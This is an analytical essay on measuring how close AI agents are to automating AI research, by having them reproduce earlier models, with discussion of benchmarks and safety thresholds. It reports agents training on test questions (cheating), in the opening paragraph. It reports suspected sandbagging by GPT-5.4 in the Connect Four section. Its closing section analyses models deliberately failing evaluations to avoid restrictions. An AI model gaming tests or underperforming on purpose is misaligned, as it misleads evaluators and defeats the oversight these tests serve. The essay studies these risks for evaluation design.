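The cheating casts some doubt on the best individual results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored the 89% on function calling, also trained on that test's questions in runs with three of the four base models. The researchers' check did not flag the 89% run, or the base model's score would have replaced the 89%, but they accept that the check can miss cheating. For a ladder, an evaluator would also have to search the training data of every successful run for the test questions, because a single missed violation could count as a reproduction.

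### Stronger agents and larger models

Post-training was still difficult even for newer agents in the autumn of 2026. In the post-training task of the Vals RSI Index, an agent has 30 hours and sixteen workstation chips to make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B better at financial research. The model's starting score is 35.4%, and the reference score is 59.4%. The best result was 44.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Seven of the 27 agents improved the model, and 18 submitted a worse one. Gemini 4 Carbon, which beat the 2019 transformer in pre-training, was among the 18.

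Claude Opus 5 came second, at 42.2%, because it found that the original model left out a required piece of information in 84% of its early search commands, and wrote training examples to correct this. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 2,500 examples by repeating 242 scripted ones, checked only that the model could finish simulated tasks, and submitted a model that scored 3.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two versions, decided that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original weights with better instructions. It came fourth, at 40.0%, but this wouldn't count as reproduction by the usual definition because the agent had not trained the model it submitted.

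The best agents do much better when the human recipe is held to the same limits. In another Singularity-Bench task, agents had 12 hours on four GB300s to write a reinforcement-learning system and use it to train GLM-4.7-Flash as a coding agent. The published human recipe solved 53.9% of the test problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 53.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 53.0% and Claude Opus 5 51.7%, and Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of these and the human result. The other eight agents were clearly worse.

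Agents also had to prepare a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a fixed round of reinforcement learning by training it further on text of their choice. After that round, Opus 5.5's model scored 31.9%, compared with 17.5% for a published human recipe. Four agents' models scored below the 9.5% that the Llama model reached without preparation. Opus 5.5 took 97% of its training text from datasets of step-by-step reasoning that the evaluators had supplied. Newer models probably wrote much of that text, which may partly explain Opus 5.5's large lead.

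These tasks cover pre-training, preparation and reinforcement learning, but in each one the agent starts from a model or program that people chose. Nobody has published a test in which an agent must build on a base model it trained itself. In the speedrun experiment, o3-mini quickly stopped improving its own scripts, which suggests that such a test would be considerably harder. A weak base model could limit every later stage, and the agent might have to repeat the most expensive one.

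### AlphaZero for Connect Four

Sherwood and co-authors, who proposed testing agents on past AI breakthroughs, tried the idea with AlphaZero. They gave coding agents three hours to build a program that learns Connect Four by playing against itself. The agents got only a short description of the task, so they had to work out or remember the details. Each of four agents made eight attempts.

Connect Four makes a good test because mathematicians have solved it. The player who moves first can always win with perfect play, and a public program called a solver plays perfectly. If an agent's program moves first and beats the solver, it has made no mistake that would have lost it the win. Programs by Claude Opus 4.7 did this in seven of eight attempts, and no other agent's programs did it in more than two. With so few attempts, the true success rates are uncertain, but a difference of seven to two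 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

When the researchers began work in January 2026, no agent could complete the task reliably. By April it was close to saturation, so it can no longer distinguish well between the strongest agents. The result is also far from a reproduction of AlphaZero, because Connect Four is much simpler than chess, shogi or Go, and three hours of training avoids the problem of coordinating thousands of chips. Programmers have also been publishing tutorials and code for AlphaZero-style Connect Four for years, and the models' training data probably included them. The experiment does show that agents can now assemble a complete learning system in an afternoon.

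GPT-5.4 used far less of its three hours than the other agents. The researchers wondered whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability in a test. In 16 further attempts, they used shorter instructions that looked less like an evaluation, and GPT-5.4 worked for much longer. This would fit sandbagging, but GPT-5.4 may also have taken the original wording as a reason to finish quickly. The extra time didn't clearly make its programs stronger. An evaluator should try several versions of the instructions before concluding that an agent can't reproduce a model on the ladder.

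### An agent that rebuilt a named model

OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, released *ForgeTrain* (May 2026), a program for pre-training its small language model MiniCPM4-0.5B. OpenBMB says an AI agent wrote the program without a single human edit. The group used it to pre-train the model in full on 64 H100s. The program used 44.13% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with about 40% for Megatron-LM, so it trained the model about a tenth faster.

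The agent repeatedly read existing training code, wrote its own version, launched a job, and used the logs to find and fix any faults. It had to pass an automatic check before moving on. At first, its program had to match the existing code's numbers bit for bit. Later, it had to train on eight chips and keep its loss within 1% of the original's over a long run. The agent then spent 30 rounds speeding up each of the main operations.

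People had therefore made most of the research decisions before the agent began. They chose the architecture, tokenizer and data, wrote the instructions and checks, and supplied a complete, working program. The agent wrote a faster version of that program, which is difficult engineering but requires no decisions about how to make a better model. The claim that the agent wrote everything also needs qualification, because the release includes a third-party software package and credits existing code for part of its attention calculation.

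It is less clear whether the new MiniCPM4-0.5B is as good as the original. *ForgeTrain* reports the training speed but no benchmark scores for the finished model. The 1% limit on the loss is also fairly loose. At a loss of 2.5, it allows a difference of 0.025, about a quarter of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's model and the OLMo recipe in Singularity-Bench. An evaluator could easily compare the new model with the original by testing both on the same benchmarks.

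At Mirendil, a researcher stepped in during the work. OpenBMB says nobody did so in its project, but its instructions and checks divided the work into stages that a less capable agent could follow. Outsiders can't judge how much this helped, because OpenBMB released the finished program without the harness that guided the agent. If it publishes the harness, as it says it will, others could remove the checks one at a time, or withhold the existing training code, and see whether the agent still succeeds.

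## What success at reproduction shows about new AI research

An agent that rebuilt GPT-3 without help would have made nothing that people didn't already have in 2020. The achievement would matter mainly as evidence about the next model. The argument from reproduction to new research has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reproducing a model takes the same skills that people used to build it.
2. Building the next model takes those skills too, and little else.
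3. So if agents can reproduce more and more recent models, they are on the way to automating AI research.

Both premises probably hold for the engineering involved, but they are much less likely to hold for choosing what to try and judging whether it worked.

### Repeating a discovery

GPT-3's developers didn't know in advance whether such a large model would be worth the money. An agent reproducing GPT-3 already knows that it was, and can skip everything that failed. Suppose a recipe combines ten ideas, and its developers tested an average of 20 ideas for each one that worked. They needed 200 experiments, whereas an agent that knows the recipe needs ten. Reproducing the recipe shows that the agent can implement good ideas, but doesn't test whether it can tell them from the 190 bad ones.

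Agents do much worse when they aren't given the method. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that 2025 conferences had singled out and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the tests and the older methods that the paper had tried to beat. The agent had up to 24 hours on one chip to find a better method. A GPT-5 agent beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own solution. With only 15 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 32%. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

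Those models are about a year old, but newer agents also struggled in Owen and Bye's experiment. The agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

ResearchGym's tasks would also suit a comparison between reproduction and discovery. When Garikaparthi and colleagues put the hidden methods back, they got close to the published scores. An evaluator could therefore run the same agent on each task with and without a description of the method. The difference in scores would show how much the agent depends on somebody else having done the research.

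This objection can be overstated, because human researchers also spend much of their time applying known ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, more of the progress came from directly applying existing techniques than from inventing new ones. Reproduction is a reasonably good test of this part of research.

### From the old model to the next one

OpenAI uses a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases of research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Reproducing an earlier model covers some of these phases much better than others.

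| Phase | Rebuilding a known model | Building the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | The evaluator has already chosen it | Many options, most of which will fail |
| Designing the approach | Public methods are enough for older models | Some of the approach has to be new |
| Building code and datasets | Necessary | Necessary, usually at a larger scale |
| Running experiments | Necessary, up to the target's size | Necessary, on the largest clusters |
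| Analysing results | The target's score shows what is good enough | No such score exists |
| Communicating findings | Hardly necessary | Other researchers have to build on them |

Epoch AI has also listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. An evaluator could mark which of these tasks a particular ladder includes, to show which ones a success leaves untested, such as running a very large cluster.

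OpenAI's agents still did little high-level planning in the first eight months of 2026. This may be because they plan badly, or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. The company's November report shows more clearly who contributed what. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

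These are recollections from a small number of people at one company, and a good suggestion in conversation is far from an independent research project. But they suggest that AI is already beginning to contribute research ideas as well as engineering. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at generating ideas for long.

Agents are also not always better at engineering than at other research work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI had success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure from August to October. However, these figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers gave agents the easy analysis and kept the hard analysis for themselves, the 58% is weak evidence of how well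 agents would judge unclear results.

According to 杨, agents did over 99% of the coding, debugging and troubleshooting for Mirendil's code model, a project that took three and a half months and cost less than $10 million in compute. Mirendil concludes that the bottleneck will move from specialist staff to compute, data and researchers' judgement. If its account is accurate, agents can already do most of the work that reproduction tests, but the project still needed a person's judgement.

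Some developers expect skill at reproduction to lead to skill at new research. The company Inherent built 310 tasks in which an agent must recreate a figure from a scientific paper without seeing the original. It used reinforcement learning on such tasks to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses coding agents as tools. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday replicates research better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and calls this a step towards AI scientists that can innovate.

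Better replication scores don't establish that agents are better at new research. Developers can also train agents specifically for reproduction, which is a problem for the ladder. Among agents without such training, those that reproduce well may also tend to be better researchers. Special training could remove that correlation, and the lag would then shrink without agents getting better at research. Giving Faraday and Opus 4.8 the same open research question would be a good way to test whether skill at reproduction carries over to new research.

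### Agents with an unanswered question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions of this kind. Each question came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't have memorised the answer or found it online. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

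One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control the traits that make up its personality. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with $3,000 for inference and separate access to chips. It could delegate work to other agents and have several AI tools review its drafts.

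The authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution, and the writing. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors. People had to fix one bug in the harness. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

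The trouble began when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches in small experiments, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could work. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent.

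A ladder would probably not reveal this weakness. An agent whose model scores below GPT-2 knows that it has more to do and that a solution exists. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves whether a negative result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. NeurIPS reviews are also inconsistent, and two of the conference's committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions when they judged the same papers. But scores of 1 and 2 are not borderline, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it attempted the detector in Codex. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left to develop the best one.

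The agents lost some of their working memory because of the harness bug, with 14 resets in one run and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design and the interpretation. They published the reviews and logs so that others can check their work.

More importantly, no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original papers took months and far more chip time. The experiment therefore shows that these agents could not produce a good conference paper in six days, but not that a human researcher would have done better in that time. The agents did not spend their full budgets, so extra time alone probably wouldn't have helped them much.

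The results fit earlier findings by Kirgis and colleagues that a similar agent could build and publish an iPhone app, and that frontier models had become far better in two years at reproducing published research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same experiment, observes that progress on easily checked tasks has led to speculation that recursive self-improvement is close. A falling lag would be another example of progress on an easily checked task.

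### What a failure can rule out

Reproduction could still be necessary for automated research, even if it isn't sufficient. In that case, a failure would be more informative than a success. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

new odds = old odds × P(result | capable) / P(result | not capable)

Suppose an evaluator initially gives an agent a 20% chance of being able to carry out AI research without people, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that an agent with this ability would reproduce the target 95% of the time, and that one that is only a good engineer would do so 60% of the time. A success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60 and raises the chance to 28%. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40 and lowers it to 3%. These probabilities are invented, but a failure will still change the estimate more than a success as long as many agents can reproduce the target without being able to do such research.

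Failure to reproduce an earlier model can rule out the ability to do new AI research only if the evaluator gives the agent the tools it would have in a laboratory, plenty of compute and several attempts. Agents in a company inherit working training code, prepared datasets and a cluster that other people maintain, so an agent that fails to rebuild GPT-3 from an empty directory might still be able to improve the company's next model.

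Agents could also speed up research considerably without being able to do all of it. If people spend a share f of their research time on work that agents can do s times as fast, the overall speedup is

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If agents took over half of the work and did it almost instantly, research would go twice as fast. That matches the rate in Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, even though people would still come up with all the ideas. If agents did their half only five times as fast as people (s = 5), the speedup would be 1.7. The formula also leaves out the wait for chips, which agents can't remove by working faster.

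The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, but most expected AI that solved the engineering benchmarks of the time to accelerate their field significantly. Success at reproduction may therefore be better evidence of a coming acceleration than of full automation.

### A lag that falls from six years to three

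Suppose two agents take the test a year apart, and the second agent's lag is half the first's. The evaluator also gives the second agent more compute and looser rules. To see how much these changes matter, the evaluator retests the older agent with the same compute and rules as the newer one.

| Fictional agent | Budget and rules | Agent's model released | Latest model rebuilt | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
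| C | 2027 | January 2027 | January 2021 | 72 months |
| D | 2028 | January 2028 | January 2025 | 36 months |
| C | 2028 | January 2027 | January 2024 | 36 months |

Between the first two results, the latest model that agents can rebuild advanced by four years in one year. Under the 2028 conditions, the older agent has the same lag as the newer one, so the new conditions account for three of those four years. Better agents account for the other year, which is just enough to keep the lag constant. A straight line through the first two lags reaches zero in January 2029, but the fall in the lag comes from the change in conditions.

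If the ladder consists of leading models, the budget would have to rise about 1,270-fold to produce the whole effect, for example from $30,000 to $38 million. The training compute of leading models has grown by about 4.1 times a year, or 283-fold over four years. Methods have also had three fewer years to improve since the newer target's release, which multiplies the compute needed by a further 1.65³, or 4.5. Nobody would overlook such an increase within one series of tests, but one could easily occur if a university ran the first test and an AI company the second.

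A much smaller increase in compute could be enough on a ladder with few targets. If the ladder had targets from January 2021 and January 2025 but none in between, and the newer target needed only slightly more compute than was available in the first year, 10% more compute might halve the lag.

Changing the success criterion can greatly change the measured result even if the agent doesn't improve. If the evaluator stopped testing abilities and required only a matching loss, an agent that could rebuild GPT-4's base model might get credit for reproducing GPT-5.2, which is almost three years newer but, on thezvi's reading, has a similar loss.

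The conditions can change even when the evaluator keeps the budget and rules the same. If the developer of the January 2025 model publishes its recipe during 2027, agent D can read it, whereas agent C had to work it out. Repeating the test with agent C in 2028 would also help separate this effect, provided both agents get the recipe. Companies sometimes withdraw old models, so the evaluator should plan the repeat while both agents are still available.

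If the lag still fell by half under equal conditions, agents would have quickly become much better at building models. That would be a serious finding, but extrapolating the lag to zero would be a mistake, because the remaining targets would be the most expensive and have the fewest published details. It would make more sense to give the new agent tasks with the method withheld, or a shadow evaluation, to see whether its research has also improved.

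### A lag of zero

A lag of zero means that an agent can rebuild the model that drives it. The new model could then do the same, and so on, without any model being better than the first. To build a better one, the agent would have to find something its developers had not found, with no existing score to show that a better result was possible.

By the time an agent matched the newest public model, the company that made it would probably be ahead again. thezvi notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. The agent would have reached the point the company was at some time earlier, as human competitors often do without ever taking the lead.

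An agent that can barely match the newest model and one that could go far beyond it would both get a lag of zero. OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project with academic and industry partners, avoids this limit by scoring agents against the human recipe they start from, which they can outperform. Beating that recipe would be evidence about the frontier only if the recipe were recent, because an agent may beat an old one just by applying what people have learned since. Each run of OpenRSI's sample pre-training task takes 18,432 H100-hours, or about $55,000 at $3 an hour.

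If the lag were zero, anyone with the agent and enough chips could build a model as good as the newest release without hiring people who already know how. Competitors and governments would have to plan for that even if agents never discovered anything new.

### Setting the lag beside company data

An outside test can't show how much research a company's agents actually do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics, most of which would require companies to track their own work. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from data on the organisation.

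Chan and colleagues propose tracking how well AI performs on tests of AI research, which include reproducing existing research. They warn that such tests can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. They also propose tracking how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. A ladder of earlier models could contribute to both metrics, because every successful run records what the agent achieved and how much compute it used.

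The other metrics would help explain a change in the lag. If the lag fell but researchers spent their time as before, the company would either not be using the new ability or be finding it less useful than the test suggested. If researchers also moved from writing code to reviewing agents' work, and compute's share of the research budget grew, automation would be much more likely.

The metrics can also show changes that a ladder misses. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Agents are clearly very valuable to these researchers while people still choose the direction, and a ladder that tests only unaided agents would not measure that value.

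Staff numbers are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because agents make each researcher more productive. A company might therefore hire more people while the lag shrinks, so a growing staff would not show that the ladder was wrong.

The most revealing data may be on how companies use AI in important decisions, such as which training runs to start. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive, so outsiders are unlikely to see it in full. A reproduction test needs only access to the agent and enough compute, so it is a useful addition when companies report little.

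### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set levels of ability at which the company must take extra precautions. The lag fits some of these levels better than others.

A ladder of earlier models can provide a measure of progress for Anthropic's threshold, because the difference between two leading models released two years apart is one way to define two years of progress. To meet the threshold, an agent would have to advance the current frontier by that much within a year, so rebuilding the later of the two old models would not be enough, even if it took only a week.

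OpenAI's "High" level depends on how much a model helps people, and an agent that fails to rebuild GPT-3 could still be an excellent assistant. In an internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The survey's comparison closely resembles the wording of the threshold, so the result is stronger evidence than any lag would be, although Chan and colleagues caution that people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

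OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has a "Critical" level. One way to reach it is for AI to make improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A ladder could include the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI could give an agent o1 and the original team's resources, ask for a model as good as o3, and time the work. If the agent took longer than the original team, it would be hard to believe that it could make new improvements five times as fast. If it took four weeks, OpenAI would still need to find out how much the agent had gained from knowing what worked.

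Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a level at which AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost. Reproduction is well suited to testing for this level, since the evaluator can choose a model that such a team built and give the agent the same budget. If the agent fails despite good tools and several attempts, that is evidence that it is below the level. A success would cover only one team's finished project, while the level requires AI to do the work of any team, including projects whose outcome nobody knows yet.

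### When an agent fails on purpose

A failed reproduction can rule out a dangerous ability only if the agent tried its best. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A model that expected restrictions after a high score could have a reason to fail on purpose, which would make the measured lag too long.

Suppose that 40% of capable agents in the earlier example fail deliberately. Their success rate drops from 95% to 57%, slightly below the 60% of agents that are only good engineers. After a failure, the chance that the agent is capable is now 21% instead of 3%. After a success, it is 19%. The test is almost useless, because both results leave the evaluator close to the original 20%.

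This problem can arise even when the model isn't scheming. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A ladder run on the public version might therefore underestimate the abilities of the model Anthropic's own researchers can use. Fable 5 still led Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, so the limits may affect some kinds of research much more than others.

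Deliberate failure can also look just like ordinary failure. In the shadow evaluations, agents stopped early and ignored instructions. Kirgis and colleagues attributed the early stopping to agents' poor sense of how much they can do in a few hours, and the ignored instructions to agents losing track of them over a long run. GPT-5.4's short attempts at Connect Four were similarly ambiguous.

Besides varying the instructions, an evaluator can test some of the smaller tasks in a reproduction separately. If an agent reliably chooses good learning rates in a separate exercise but makes an elementary mistake with them in the full run, the evaluator should investigate. The mismatch wouldn't prove that the agent underperformed deliberately, because it may have lost track of its earlier work. The check would also miss a model that underperformed consistently in both settings.

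A verified success at rebuilding a model such as GPT-3 is much harder to dismiss than a failure, which may only mean that the agent held back. The true lag is therefore no longer than the shortest one an evaluator has confirmed under the same conditions. Companies can safely use that confirmed lag to decide that precautions are due. Before using a long lag to decide that precautions are unnecessary, they should give the evaluator a version of the model without research restrictions and look for signs that the model held back.
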